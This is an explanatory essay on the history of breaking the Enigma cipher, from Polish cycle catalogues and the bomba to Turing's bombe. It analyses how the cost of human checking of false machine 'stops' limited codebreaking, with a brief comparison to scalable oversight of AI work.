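# Codebreaking History and the Economics of Automated versus Manual Verification

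## Ciphers, keys and what it costs to test a guess

Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, means reading secret messages without the senders' consent or the secret settings they used. For centuries codebreakers worked with pencil and paper. In the 1920s armed forces began to encipher their messages by machine, and in the 1930s codebreakers began to build machines that tested guesses about the secret settings far faster than a clerk could. The contest between machine encipherment and machine codebreaking ran through the Second World War and into the computer age. It raises the general question of when checking by machine can defeat concealment by machine.

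Every guess takes time and effort to test, and whoever encrypts a message can usually force codebreakers to test more guesses. Testing by machine takes little effort but lets through some wrong guesses, which a person then has to check. The time people spend checking them can easily matter more than the machine's speed.

AI safety researchers now face a similar division of labour in scalable oversight, their name for methods meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard or too plentiful to judge unaided. In many of these methods, one AI system checks another's work and a person judges what remains. Codebreaking is a useful comparison because codebreakers ran such an arrangement for decades, against opponents trying to defeat it, and left figures for the resources it took. The comparison is only partial, because a codebreaker who finds the right key can usually tell, whereas someone reading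 a long piece of AI-written research may never get such clear confirmation that it is right.

### Codebreaking as a problem of checking

A cipher turns a message into ciphertext, the scrambled text that the sender transmits. The sender and receiver share a key, the secret setting that determines how the cipher scrambles the message. In the Caesar cipher, one of the oldest, the key is a number from 0 to 25, and each letter moves that many places along the alphabet.

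*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published by the American mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949, set out the theory that still frames the subject. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher is in use and differs from the intended receiver only in lacking the key. The assumption is pessimistic, but Shannon thought it realistic because an enemy will eventually find out the system.

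Codebreaking is therefore largely a problem of verification. Anyone who knows the system can produce endless candidates (possible keys, or parts of keys). The difficulty is telling the right one from the wrong ones without too much work. The simplest test is to decipher the ciphertext with the candidate and see whether the result makes sense. A codebreaker can often do better by guessing a stretch of the original message, called a crib, and looking for keys that would turn it into the ciphertext. German army operators, for instance, spelled out the letter S as "Siegfried", so a message that mentioned an SS unit was likely to contain "SiegfriedSiegfried". Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, tried that crib on a real message from July 1941, using a software simulation of the British wartime codebreaking machine. The simulation found the largest part of the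 key within seconds.

### The Enigma machine

That message came from an Enigma, a cipher machine that German manufacturer Arthur Scherbius's firm produced in the 1920s. According to R. A. Ratcliff's history *Delusions of Intelligence*, the firm promoted it as portable, easy to use and statistically secure, with over 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter typed. The German navy adopted a modified version in 1926, and the army soon followed.

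An Enigma looks like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When the operator presses a key, current from a battery runs through the machine and lights the lamp for the cipher letter. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) traces the path. The current first passes through the plugboard, where cables swap pairs of letters, and then through three rotors from right to left. Each rotor is a disc with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wiring between them, so that a letter goes in at one place and comes out at another. The reflector then changes the letter again and sends the current back through all three rotors by a different route. Finally, the current crosses the plugboard again and reaches the lamp.

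The right-hand rotor moves one place at every keystroke. A notch on its ring moves the middle rotor once every 26 keystrokes, and the middle rotor moves the left-hand one in the same way but far less often. The substitution therefore changes with every letter. Older attacks relied on counting letters, because the most common cipher letter in a long message probably stood for a common letter of the language. Enigma's cipher letters tended to appear about equally often, so counting them did not help the codebreaker.

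The reflector let the same machine, at the same settings, both encipher and decipher, which was convenient in the field. It also meant that no letter could encipher to itself, so a codebreaker could slide a crib along the ciphertext and discard every position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext.

Each day the operators on a radio network set up their machines from a printed key list, which gave the choice and order of the rotors (the wheel order), the positions of the rings and the plugboard pairs. The operator then chose a starting position of the rotors for each message. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts the possibilities for the common three-rotor machine, with rotors whose wiring the codebreaker already knows:

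| Part of the key | Calculation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel order, three rotors out of five | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Starting positions of the rotors | 26 × 26 × 26 | 17,576 |
| Ring positions that affect the cipher | 26 × 26 | 676 |
| Plugboard with ten cables | 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| All together | product of the above | about 10²³ |

The plugboard figure counts the ways to choose 20 of the 26 letters and pair them. For an opponent who does not know the rotor or reflector wiring, Miller's total rises to about 3 × 10¹¹⁴. Miller also quotes a German cryptographer who studied the matter and judged a solution "so far removed from practical possibility" that one had to regard the machine as virtually unbreakable, provided the Germans handled their keys correctly.

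### Why the total number of keys misleads

Multiplying the rows of that table measures the difficulty correctly only if the codebreaker has to guess every part of the key at once. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct digit, a thief needs at most forty tries.

Shannon made the point with simple substitution, the cipher used in newspaper puzzles, which replaces the ordinary alphabet with a fixed scrambled one. It has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A device that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find the right one, yet people can solve these puzzles in one sitting. They guess one letter at a time and check each guess against how often the letter occurs and which letters appear next to it, so each test eliminates a huge number of keys. If every test could split the remaining keys in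 half, about 88 tests would be enough. Shannon called the possibility of this kind of attack the "crucial weakness of most ciphering systems".

Enigma was harder to solve in parts than a newspaper puzzle, but it could be done. The plugboard accounts for most of the possible keys, and its setting stays the same throughout a message. Ostwald and Weierud worked out that if a codebreaker has the rotors exactly right and leaves the plugboard empty, about 10 per cent of the letters come out correct on average. Another 19 per cent or so come out as the plugboard partner of the correct letter, and the rest is noise. A statistical test can detect this faint signal in a long enough message, so the codebreaker can search the rotors first. With the rings left at one setting, there are 60 × 17,576, or 1,054,560, cases to try. The program then searches the ring settings, and after that the plugboard, one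 cable at a time, keeping a trial cable if the text begins to look more like German. James Gillogly published this method in 1995. With ten cables in use, it succeeded only on a message of 1,463 letters, far above the German army's limit of 250, and later work has had to refine it.

Ostwald and Weierud's desktop computer could make about ten million trial decipherments a second. In their refined search, the rotors and the right-hand ring give some 27 million combinations, and trying every plugboard setting with each combination would take about thirteen million years at that rate. Their program avoided this and finished the search for one 46-letter message in roughly 28 hours.

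The number of keys is only loosely tied to the difficulty of finding the right one, as adding cables shows. Thirteen cables, the most the board could take, allow only 7.9 trillion arrangements, about a nineteenth of the number with ten. But thirteen cables leave no letter unswapped, which makes the faint signal fainter. When Ostwald and Weierud re-enciphered the July 1941 message with thirteen cables, their program took about thirty times as long to break it. The number of cables made no difference to the wartime British machine, which worked from cribs. A cipher's strength therefore also depends on which parts of the key the opponent can test separately, and that varies with the attack.

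### How a codebreaker recognises the right answer

Codebreakers can test a candidate key because natural language is redundant, meaning that most strings of letters are nonsense and that what a reader has already seen narrows down what can come next. If every string of letters were a sensible message, every key would yield a plausible text, and the codebreaker would have no grounds for preferring one key to another.

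Shannon showed how each additional letter narrowed the likely readings of a five-letter Caesar ciphertext, which has only 26 possible readings. After three letters, four readings were still reasonably likely. After four letters, two remained, CREA and PERN, and the wrong one, PERN, was more likely, at 63 per cent to 37. The fifth letter identified the correct reading, because it extended CREA to CREAS (as in "crease") and PERN to PERNF.

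The length of ciphertext at which the solution becomes unique is the unicity distance. For most ordinary ciphers Shannon estimated it as

unicity distance = H / D

where H is the key entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of keys if all are equally likely, and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. With both in bits, simple substitution has H = log₂(26!), or about 88.4. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, while a letter of English text carries only about 1.5, because so much of it is predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, does the division: 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6, or about 28 letters.

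That answer is close to Shannon's own figure of about 27 letters partly by luck. Shannon put the redundancy of English lower, at roughly 2.3 bits a letter, for which simple division gives 38 letters. He reached 27 by correcting for the fact that a short message does not contain every letter of the alphabet and so does not use the whole key. Experience supports the range, since there is nearly always one solution with 30 letters and it is usually easy to find several with 20.

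For Enigma, Ostwald and Weierud take a key of about 72 bits and a redundancy of 3.1 bits for German army text, which gives around 23 letters. This is a remarkably small number for a machine with so many settings, and the reason is that unicity distance grows with the logarithm of the number of keys. Doubling the number of keys doubles the work of trying them all, but it adds only one bit to H, and the codebreaker needs about a third of a letter more to recognise the right answer. Extra keys make the answer expensive to reach without making it much harder to recognise. (The one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message, escapes this reasoning altogether.)

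When a ciphertext is close to the minimum length needed to identify its key, wrong keys can also produce plausible text. By Shannon's approximation, the expected number of keys that do so by chance for n letters of ciphertext is 2 to the power H − nD. For a 20-letter Enigma message, that is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand false solutions, and no amount of computing would show which key was right. At 30 letters, the expected number falls to about one in two million.

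However, a machine's test is cruder than a human reader's judgment, and it fails sooner. Ostwald and Weierud's software scores a text by its three-letter groups. On one 27-letter message, it found the true reading and then replaced it with a false one that scored higher. They suggest adding a better check, which would search the few candidates that survive the quick test for words the army unit is known to have used.

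### What a search costs

The expense of a search can be put in one line. The formula is this report's own simplification and comes from none of the works named so far:

total cost = setup + N × m + N × f × h

N is the number of candidates the machine tests, m is the cost of one machine test, f is the fraction of candidates the machine wrongly passes, and h is the cost of one human check. N is usually far smaller than the number of keys. For an Enigma search that finds the rotor settings first, N would be 1,054,560, compared with 10²³ keys.

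All the terms had counterparts in wartime practice. According to Wilcox, the British bombe took 35 to 50 minutes to set up for a new job and another ten minutes for each change of wheel order. When it stopped at a setting it could not reject, the operator wrote the setting down, a colleague tried it on a separate checking machine, and the result went to a cryptanalyst. People therefore checked candidates in two stages, and the cryptanalysts, who were scarcer, saw them last.

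Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that there are a million candidates, setup takes an hour, and each machine test takes a hundredth of a second. The machine wrongly passes one candidate in a thousand, a person needs five minutes to check each of those, and an hour of machine time costs the same as an hour of a person's time. The machine finishes testing in 2.8 hours but leaves a thousand false candidates, which take 83 hours to check, about 95 per cent of the 87-hour total. Doubling the machine's speed would save less than an hour and a half, while halving the number of false candidates it passes would save nearly 42 hours. Human checking takes longer than machine testing whenever the rate of false passes times the human time per check (f × h) is greater than the machine time per test (m). In this example, that happens when the machine wrongly passes more than one candidate in 30,000.

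The formula has no term for two errors that mattered: the machine could reject the right key, for example because the crib was mistaken, and the person who made the final check could misjudge the result.

The concealing side can multiply N by k, which takes it c hours of work and raises the search time to setup + k × N × (m + f × h). The Germans did something similar when they increased the general stock of Enigma rotors from three to five, which raised the number of wheel orders from 6 to 60. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in N raises the total from 87 hours to 862. Nearly all of the increase is human work, because people have ten times as many false candidates to check. The change favours the concealing side if c is less than the extra 775 hours. Besides the work of making new hardware, c includes getting it to every station on the network and making sure operators use it without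 mistakes.

The Germans bought a rotor once, while their opponents had to find a new key for each network every day. But as Ostwald and Weierud point out, breaking a single message revealed the day's key for its network, so one search often let the codebreakers read hundreds of other messages as well.

The multiplication also holds only if the codebreaker cannot test the new part of the key separately. If a separate test exists, k new settings add roughly k tests to the search rather than multiplying the search as the designer expected. Shannon therefore advised designers to make a considerable amount of the key act on each small piece of the message, so that a codebreaker could not confirm a guess at one part of the key on its own. He counted a cipher a practical success if breaking it took the enemy so long that the information was out of date.

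## Polish methods against Enigma, 1932–1939

The Polish mathematicians Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski were the first to find a part of the military Enigma's key that they could test on its own. The Polish Cipher Bureau hired them in September 1932, after they had taken its codebreaking course for mathematics students who knew German. They exploited the six letters at the start of every message.

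### The doubled indicator

The day's key list also gave the whole network one basic position for the rotors. An operator used this position to tell the receiver which starting position he had chosen for his message, say RBG. He set the rotors to the basic position, typed RBGRBG and sent the six letters that lit up, a group known as the indicator. Then he turned the rotors to RBG and enciphered the message. Radio reception was sometimes poor, and Copeland explains in *Enigma* that the repetition let the receiver check that the three letters had arrived correctly.

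Repeating the message key also gave an eavesdropper a check, because the first and fourth letters of an indicator stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. All operators on the network started from the same basic position each day, so the same six substitutions produced every indicator that day.

Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three indicators from one day as an example: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. In the first, the operator typed some unknown letter that came out as d in first place and as v in fourth. Enigma is reversible, so typing d in first place would give back the unknown letter, and typing that letter in fourth place gives v. The first and fourth substitutions, taken one after the other, therefore turn d into v, and a codebreaker can write this down without knowing the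 letter in between. The second indicator shows v turning into p, and the third shows p turning into f. The chain so far is d-v-p-f. More indicators extend it until it comes back to d after ten letters, and the remaining letters form closed chains of their own. Mathematicians call these chains cycles. With 60 to 80 messages from one day, Rejewski could usually complete all three sets:

| Letters of the indicator | Cycles | Lengths |
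|---|---|---|
| First and fourth | dvpfkxgzyo, eijmunqlht, bc, rw, a, s | 10, 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Second and fifth | blfqveoum, hjpswizrn, axt, cgy, d, k | 9, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Third and sixth | abviktjgfcqny, duzrehlxwpsmo | 13, 13 |

The lengths come in pairs because the reflector makes each substitution a set of 13 swaps, and Rejewski proved that combining two such sets always produces such pairs.

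The plugboard affects which letters appear in the cycles but not the cycles' lengths, which depend only on the rotors and the reflector. Suppose d and e have no cables and the Germans connect them to each other. Every d in the table becomes an e and every e a d, so the first two cycles now read evpfkxgzyo and dijmunqlht, still with ten letters each. At the time the Germans used six cables, which they could arrange in about 100 billion ways, but the Poles could ignore these arrangements when comparing cycle lengths. That left six wheel orders with 17,576 rotor positions for each, or 105,456 candidates.

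### The documents from Hans-Thilo Schmidt

None of this was much use for reading messages until Rejewski knew the rotor wiring. He guessed that operators often chose lazy settings such as AAA, which let him work out the six substitutions from their combinations. He then wrote each substitution as an equation with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand rotor, and everything to the left of that rotor treated as one unit. He did not know whether the equations had a solution.

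On 9 December 1932 Rejewski's superiors handed him four documents, according to Welchman's *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (1986). Two were instruction manuals, and two listed the daily keys for September and October 1932. The keys included the plugboard settings, which left only two unknowns in his equations and made them solvable. The two months happened to fall in different quarters, and the Germans changed the wheel order every quarter at that time, so Rejewski could recover two rotors by the same method. The third rotor and the reflector followed. He also needed a lucky guess that the fixed wiring between the plugboard and the rotors ran in alphabetical order.

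The documents came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a civilian employee of the German army's cipher office who sold secrets to French intelligence. Durand-Richard and Guillot report in *From Poznań to Bletchley Park* that the French paid him 10,000 marks in November 1931 for a first batch, including the Enigma manual. France's own codebreakers saw no use for it, and the British declined to share the cost. In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski called the intelligence material "the decisive factor" in breaking the machine's secrets. He later saw another route, which required two days with the same rotor settings but different plugboard settings. Such a pair should turn up within several hundred days. But the work would have been long, and he was not sure the bureau's director would have kept paying several people to do it with no certainty of success.

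### The catalogue

From January 1933 the bureau was reading current German messages. For the first few years the three men found each day's key largely by hand, using a method that relied on the 14 letters left unswapped by the six cables. In October 1936 the Germans began to vary the number of cables between five and eight, which made the method harder to apply. New networks with their own daily keys also kept appearing. The team went back to the cycle lengths, which the cables did not affect.

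Rejewski designed the cyclometer to measure cycle lengths. It joined two sets of Enigma rotors, with the right-hand rotor of the second set three places ahead of the first, and had a lamp and a switch for each letter. Switching on one letter sent current back and forth between the two sets until it returned to where it had started, lighting every lamp on its path. The number of lit lamps was the combined length of that letter's cycle and its twin. The operator noted the lengths on a card, moved the rotors forward one place and began again.

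Each reading took only seconds, but making all 105,456 took more than a year alongside the daily codebreaking. Afterwards, finding a key took 10 to 15 minutes. The codebreakers worked out the day's cycles from the indicators, looked up the cycle lengths in the card index and read off the wheel order and rotor positions. They worked out the plugboard settings by comparing the letters in the day's cycles with those the rotors alone would produce. They found the ring settings separately, which was easier because most messages began with ANX ("an" is German for "to", and X stood for a space).

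The catalogue moved most of the machine testing (N × m in the cost formula given earlier) into setup. The team tested every candidate once, in advance, and could reuse the results for every network and every day.

The catalogued results held only while the Germans kept the same rotors and reflector. On 2 November 1937, just as the cards were ready, the Germans introduced a new reflector, so the team had to work out its wiring and measure everything again. A two-week comparison in early 1938 found that, with the second catalogue, the bureau was deciphering 75 per cent of the Enigma traffic its stations picked up. Rejewski thought that a few more staff could have raised this to 90 per cent. On 15 September 1938, the Germans changed the indicator procedure, which made the catalogue useless for every network except one.

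### Perforated sheets and the bomba

Under the new rules, each operator made up his own basic position for every message and sent it in clear. He then enciphered his three chosen letters twice, as before. The indicators of one day no longer came from the same six substitutions, so the Poles could not collect cycles from them. The letters sent in clear revealed the differences between rotor positions, but not the true positions, which also depended on the secret ring settings. If one operator announced RTJ and another RTM, the second man's right-hand rotor stood three places further on.

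The doubling still left a trace. In about one indicator in nine, the same letter appeared twice, three places apart, as W does in WAHWIK. This can happen only at rotor positions whose cycle pattern contains single-letter cycles, which make up about 40 per cent of all positions. The plugboard can neither create nor remove such cycles, so each repeated letter let the codebreakers discard some 60 per cent of the candidates.

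Zygalski found a way to run this test with paper. Each wheel order required 26 large sheets, one for each position of the left-hand rotor. Each sheet had a grid of the positions of the other two rotors, with a hole wherever a one-letter cycle occurred. For each message with a repeated letter, the codebreakers added the matching sheet to a pile, shifted by the difference between the announced positions. Light shone through only where all the sheets had a hole. With one pile, the codebreakers could test 676 candidates at once, and 26 piles covered a wheel order.

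Ten repeated letters, the number Rejewski mentions, would leave about 11 of the 105,456 candidates by chance (105,456 × 0.4¹⁰). Twenty would eliminate practically all but the correct one. Durand-Richard and Guillot say the method required about 180 messages, which would contain roughly 20 repeats, and that a solution took a few hours. Making the sheets was the laborious part. The team cut about a thousand holes in each with razor blades, and six wheel orders required 156 sheets.

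Rejewski designed a machine, the bomba, which applied a stricter test to fewer indicators. It needed three indicators in which the same letter repeated, such as WAHWIK, DWJMWR and RAWKTW. The codebreakers guessed that the plugboard left W unchanged. The bomba contained six sets of Enigma rotors in three pairs, one pair for each indicator, and the operators spaced the pairs according to the announced positions. Within each pair, one set stood three places ahead of the other. A motor drove all six sets through the 17,576 positions with W as the input to each. The machine stopped wherever both sets in every pair turned W into the same letter, though that letter could differ from pair to pair. A clerk then tested that position on a replica Enigma.

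Using three indicators limited the number of false stops the clerk had to check. A wrong position satisfies one pair by chance about one time in 25, so a search with a single indicator would stop about 700 times for each wheel order. At five minutes per check, the figure used in the earlier invented example, the clerk would need 58 hours to check the stops from a two-hour run. With three indicators, the expected number of chance stops is about one.

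Link (2009), in *Resurrecting Bomba Kryptologiczna*, simulated the Polish bomba in software and used it to break a real German message of 21 September 1938. The day's other indicators had not survived, so Link generated substitutes from the known key. The simulation stopped at several settings, so Link deciphered the message's own indicators at each one and looked for the setting that produced the most repeated letters. Link estimates that the original machine tested two or three positions a second and needed 100 to 120 minutes for a wheel order. A person testing one position a minute would have needed more than two months for all six orders. The AVA radio factory in Warsaw delivered six of the machines in November 1938, so the bureau could run all six wheel orders at once and finish within two hours.

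If W had a cable, the bomba passed over the right key without stopping. With five to eight cables in use, the guess that W had none was right about half the time. Zygalski's sheets did not depend on this guess.

### From six wheel orders to sixty

On 15 December 1938, about a month after the bombs arrived, the Germans issued two extra rotors, which raised the number of wheel orders tenfold. The Poles first had to work out how the new rotors were wired. They managed it because the Sicherheitsdienst, the Nazi party's intelligence service, had received the new rotors but was still using the indicator procedure that the other networks had dropped in September, so Rejewski's 1932 method worked on its messages.

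Knowing the wiring did not reduce the number of wheel orders:

| | Three rotors | Five rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel orders | 6 | 60 |
| Bombs for a two-hour search | 6 | 60 |
| Longest search with six bombs | 2 hours | about 17 hours |
| Perforated sheets | 156 | 1,560 |
| Holes to cut | about 156,000 | about 1.56 million |

Durand-Richard and Guillot write that the bureau could not afford sixty bombs. Even running the new wheel orders on the existing six would have required 36 copies of each new rotor, and according to Copeland the factory could not make them fast enough. The team had finished two out of six sets of sheets in the three months since September, on top of its other duties. At that pace, the missing 58 sets would have taken more than seven years.

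Two weeks later the Germans also raised the number of cables to as many as ten. Ten cables leave only six letters unswapped, so the guess that the bomba relied on would be right less than a quarter of the time. Together, the two changes would have raised the machine time for each key found about twentyfold.

Rejewski called the new rotors "a change in the quantity but not in the quality" of the work, and he was right about the mathematics. But the bureau could now read the army's messages only on days when the three original rotors were in use, about one day in ten. In July 1939 the Sicherheitsdienst also adopted the new indicator procedure, and the older methods stopped working on its messages too. The Poles had the ideas they needed but not enough labour and equipment. The British, with more people and money, had two complete sets of sheets for all sixty wheel orders by January 1940.

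### The handover of July 1939

With a German attack on Poland looming, the bureau invited French and British codebreakers to Pyry, near Warsaw, on 25 and 26 July 1939. The Poles explained their methods, showed the bomba and the sheets, and promised each ally a replica Enigma. Dilly Knox, the chief British specialist, had been stuck on the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, and he asked about it first. Copeland thinks that without the Poles the British might not have learned the rotor wiring until May 1940, when they captured Enigma machines in Norway. Gordon Welchman built up the section that attacked German army and air force Enigma at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He wrote that the machine itself and the knowledge that Enigma could be broken mattered most. The bomba was already ineffective by the time of the meeting, and Welchman thought later writers had greatly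 exaggerated its importance.

All the Polish methods relied on operators enciphering the three-letter message key twice, a procedure the Germans could drop at any time. Unlike adding rotors, this change required no new hardware, and it would save each operator three keystrokes per message. The German army and air force ordered it on 1 May 1940. The Zygalski sheets immediately stopped working on every network but one, which closed two weeks later. By then, the British mathematician Alan Turing had designed a machine that used cribs (guessed passages of the message text) and did not need the repeated key.

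## How the British bombe rejected wrong settings

The Polish bomba relied on a guess that one particular letter had no plugboard cable. Turing wanted a test that worked whatever the plugboard did, and he described it in a wartime manual for his colleagues at Bletchley Park, published in 1999 as *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*. The British bombe applied this test to each rotor position in turn and ruled out nearly all those that could not have turned a crib into its ciphertext. People had to check the rest, and how much they could check determined which cribs were worth trying.

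### From crib to menu

Turing's worked example uses the phrase "keine Zusätze zum Vorbericht", German for "no additions to the preliminary report". German operators wrote ä as AE and ch as Q, so the crib has 25 letters:

| Position | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | KEINE | ZUSAE | TZEZU | MVORB | ERIQT |
| Ciphertext | DAEDA | QOZSI | QMMKB | ILGMP | WHAIV |

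The Enigma turned E into A at positions 2 and 5, and I into E at position 3. Enigma is reversible, so the direction does not matter. A codebreaker can therefore draw a diagram, called the menu, in which each pair is a line between two letters, labelled with its position.

Turing left out positions 16 to 19, on the assumption that the middle rotor had moved somewhere in that stretch. The other 21 pairs join 13 letters into one network, with two small fragments left over. The network contains closures, which are routes that lead back to the letter where they began. Turing listed five independent ones that start from E:

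| Closure | Positions in the crib |
|---|---|
| E–A–E | 2, 5 |
| E–I–E | 3, 10 |
| E–A–I–E | 2, 23, 3 |
| E–A–S–Z–Q–I–E | 2, 9, 8, 6, 24, 3 |
| E–M–Z–S–A–E | 13, 12, 8, 9, 5 |

A closure provides a test that does not depend on the plugboard. A cable joins E to an unknown letter, called its partner, and a letter without a cable is its own partner. When the German operator typed E at position 2, the plugboard changed it to E's partner before the current reached the rotors. The lamp for A lit up, so the rotors must have turned E's partner into A's partner. The same two letters occur at position 5, so the rotors there turn A's partner back into E's partner. E's partner must therefore come back unchanged after going through the rotors at position 2 and then at position 5, however the Germans arranged the cables. Longer closures work in the same way but pass through more partners before they return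 to E's.

The codebreaker does not know E's partner, but it can only be one of 26 letters. At the right rotor position, the true partner comes back unchanged from all five closures. At a wrong position, a letter has about a 1 in 26 chance of coming back unchanged from any one closure, so it very rarely does so from all five.

### How one false guess leads to the others

The bombe ran this test electrically, using copies of the Enigma's rotors with separate input and output contacts so engineers could connect several sets in a row. The five closures needed 18 sets. A motor advanced all the sets together, so their positions stayed as many steps apart as the corresponding letters of the crib.

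The simplest procedure was to assume one partner for E, say K, test it at all 17,576 rotor positions, and then start again with another letter. That would have taken 26 runs for each wheel order. Turing and his colleagues asked electrical engineers for a device that could test all 26 letters at once. The engineers were probably a few months from a working design when a mathematical solution made the device unnecessary.

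The solution was to connect the far end of every closure back to the beginning. If one assumed partner for E leads to a different partner, the current goes round again and produces the consequences of that one too. These further deductions rule out other false partners, although Turing conceded that at first sight the process "seems quite useless", because E can have only one partner and the original guess has already failed. The deductions are reversible, so if X leads to I, then I leads to X, and both must be false. The true partner leads only to itself, so no chain of deductions from a false guess can reach it.

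Turing's example shows how far one false guess can spread. At the right rotor position, E's partner is L. Suppose the codebreaker guesses X instead:

| Positions used | Starting from | Further partners of E that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | X | I, W, Z, U, T, M, F, V, N |
| 2, 5 | X | O, K, P, S, D |
| 3, 10 | O | C, G, B, R, A, Q, H, E |
| 2, 23, 3 | A and P | Y, J |

The guess X therefore leads to 24 other letters, all of them false, and leaves only L.

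On the bombe, each letter of the menu had a cable of 26 wires, one for each possible partner. The operator guessed E's partner by putting a voltage on any one wire of E's cable. At the right rotor position, a wrong guess made every wire live except the true partner's, while a correct guess made only its own wire live. At a wrong position, the voltage usually spread to all 26 wires, and the machine moved on. The bombe stopped whenever at least one wire stayed dead, so a single electrical test covered all 26 guesses. Jackson, in *Bombe Speed*, puts the interval between tests at 24 milliseconds on the three-rotor machines, which could go through all 17,576 positions in 10.4 minutes if they never stopped.

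One closure is not enough to make all 26 wires live. In Turing's example, E–I–E joins ten letters in one ring and ten in another, and leaves J, K, L, P, S and Y each on its own. These are the paired cycles that Rejewski had studied in the German indicators. Because the cycles always come in pairs, a closure with two links can never join all 26 letters, and a bombe with only that closure would stop at every position. *Action This Day*, Weinbaum's master's thesis on the attacks on Enigma, shows that the same is true of any single closure with an even number of links.

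Adding closures greatly reduces the number of stops. Weinbaum calculates that two closures, treated as random, make every wire live at about 96 per cent of positions, which leaves some 700 stops for each wheel order. With three closures, the average in Weinbaum's simulations fell to about 30. Carter writes in *The Turing Bombe* that the prototype needed a menu with at least three closures, which only a small proportion of intercepted messages provided.

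### Welchman's diagonal board

In Turing's first design, menu letters outside the closures did not reduce the number of stops, because current that flowed out along a branch of the menu could not return. Welchman found a way to use these letters, based on the fact that if A's partner is N, then N's partner must be A. Every deduction about one letter is therefore also a deduction about another.

For example, if the machine tests the false guess that E's partner is X, the rotors at position 2 turn X into N, so A's partner would have to be N. N is also on the menu, at the end of a branch that runs through D and K to Z. Once the machine also treats A as N's partner, current can flow along that branch to Z, which is part of two closures, and produce more false conclusions there.

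Welchman's diagonal board made these connections with fixed wiring. It was a square of 26 by 26 terminals, with a row for each letter and a column for each possible partner. A wire joined each terminal to its mirror image across the diagonal, so row A, column N was connected to row N, column A. Of the 325 wires, a menu of 12 letters used 66, one for every pair of letters on it. The wires represented facts true of any Enigma plugboard, so they could spread a false guess further but could never connect it to the true partner. The new arrangement also needed only one set of rotors for each letter pair in the crib. Turing's five closures share many positions, so 11 sets could replace 18.

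Turing wrote that Welchman made his discovery when it was clear that the codebreakers would have to work with much shorter cribs than the bombe could then handle. Carter reports a slightly different account from Joan Murray, a mathematician who worked on the bombe. She said that Welchman first wanted to make it easier to use menus that fell into separate pieces, and that Turing soon realised the board would also let the bombe test all 26 partners at once without needing several closures. With the board, a menu with one closure was often sufficient, and a long enough menu could work with none.

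### Estimating the number of stops

A codebreaker choosing between menus needed to know how many false stops each would produce. Turing's estimate for a menu in one connected piece was

stops per wheel order = 26^(4 − c) × H

where c is the number of closures and H is a factor that depends on the number of letters on the menu. A wheel order has 26³ rotor positions, and E (or whichever letter the codebreaker starts from) has 26 possible partners, which makes 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations. A wrong combination satisfies each closure by chance about one time in 26, so every closure divides the number by 26. H is the fraction of the remaining combinations that the diagonal board fails to reject. It falls as letters are added, because there are more deductions that can contradict each other.

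For 12 letters, H is 0.0018. With one closure, the estimate is 17,576 × 0.0018, or about 32 stops. With two, it is 676 × 0.0018, or about 1.2. The same calculation for other menus gives:

| Letters on the menu | H | No closure | One closure | Two closures | Three closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.087 | 39,757 | 1,529 | 59 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 7,312 | 281 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.0018 | 823 | 32 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
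| 14 | 0.000095 | 43 | 1.7 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.0000023 | 1.1 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

Turing's example, with 13 letters and five closures, was far stronger than it needed to be. It would give about one false stop in 58,000 wheel orders.

Turing called his method for obtaining the values of H "very tedious and uninteresting" and did not explain it, but later tests support the values. In *From Bombe 'stops' to Enigma keys*, Carter reports running two 14-letter menus through all sixty wheel orders on a computer emulation of the bombe. The menu without a closure produced 2,373 stops, or 40 per wheel order, against Turing's estimate of 43. The menu with one closure produced 101 stops, or 1.7 per wheel order, against his estimate of 1.6.

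Weinbaum is more critical, because the formula ignores the length of the closures and does not count every kind of stop. In simulations without the diagonal board, menus with one closure averaged 17,003 stops against a predicted 17,576, and menus with three closures averaged 30 against a predicted 26. Errors of this size would hardly have affected the choice between a menu that gave two stops and one that gave thirty.

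Longer cribs may look better in the table, but they were more likely to include a move of the middle rotor, which moved once in every 26 letters at a point that depended on the unknown ring setting. If it moved partway through the crib, the bombe's rotors no longer matched the Enigma's and every stop was false. A menu that covered 14 letters of a message had roughly an even chance of failing in this way. Turing's remedy for a 25-letter crib was to try up to five assumptions about where the rotor had moved, leaving out four letter pairs each time, but each assumption required another run. The crib itself could also be wrong. Carter quotes an estimate that a single menu could normally be expected to succeed no more than 30 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent for a pair of menus designed to get round the rotor movement.

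### How many stops people could check

Each stop gave a wheel order, a rotor position and a partner for one letter. Turing thought the work of recording and testing stops made it "hardly feasible" to run a crib that gave more than five stops per wheel order.

The US Army's 6812th Signal Security Detachment, which ran bombes in London from February 1944, reached a similar limit. Its *US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945) estimated that one man could comfortably check at most about four stops per wheel order, in a run that took 15 to 20 minutes. At this limit, a menu tried on all sixty wheel orders would produce 240 stops. A 12-letter menu with one closure would produce about 1,900, eight times as many as the checker could handle, although the bombe could run it without difficulty.

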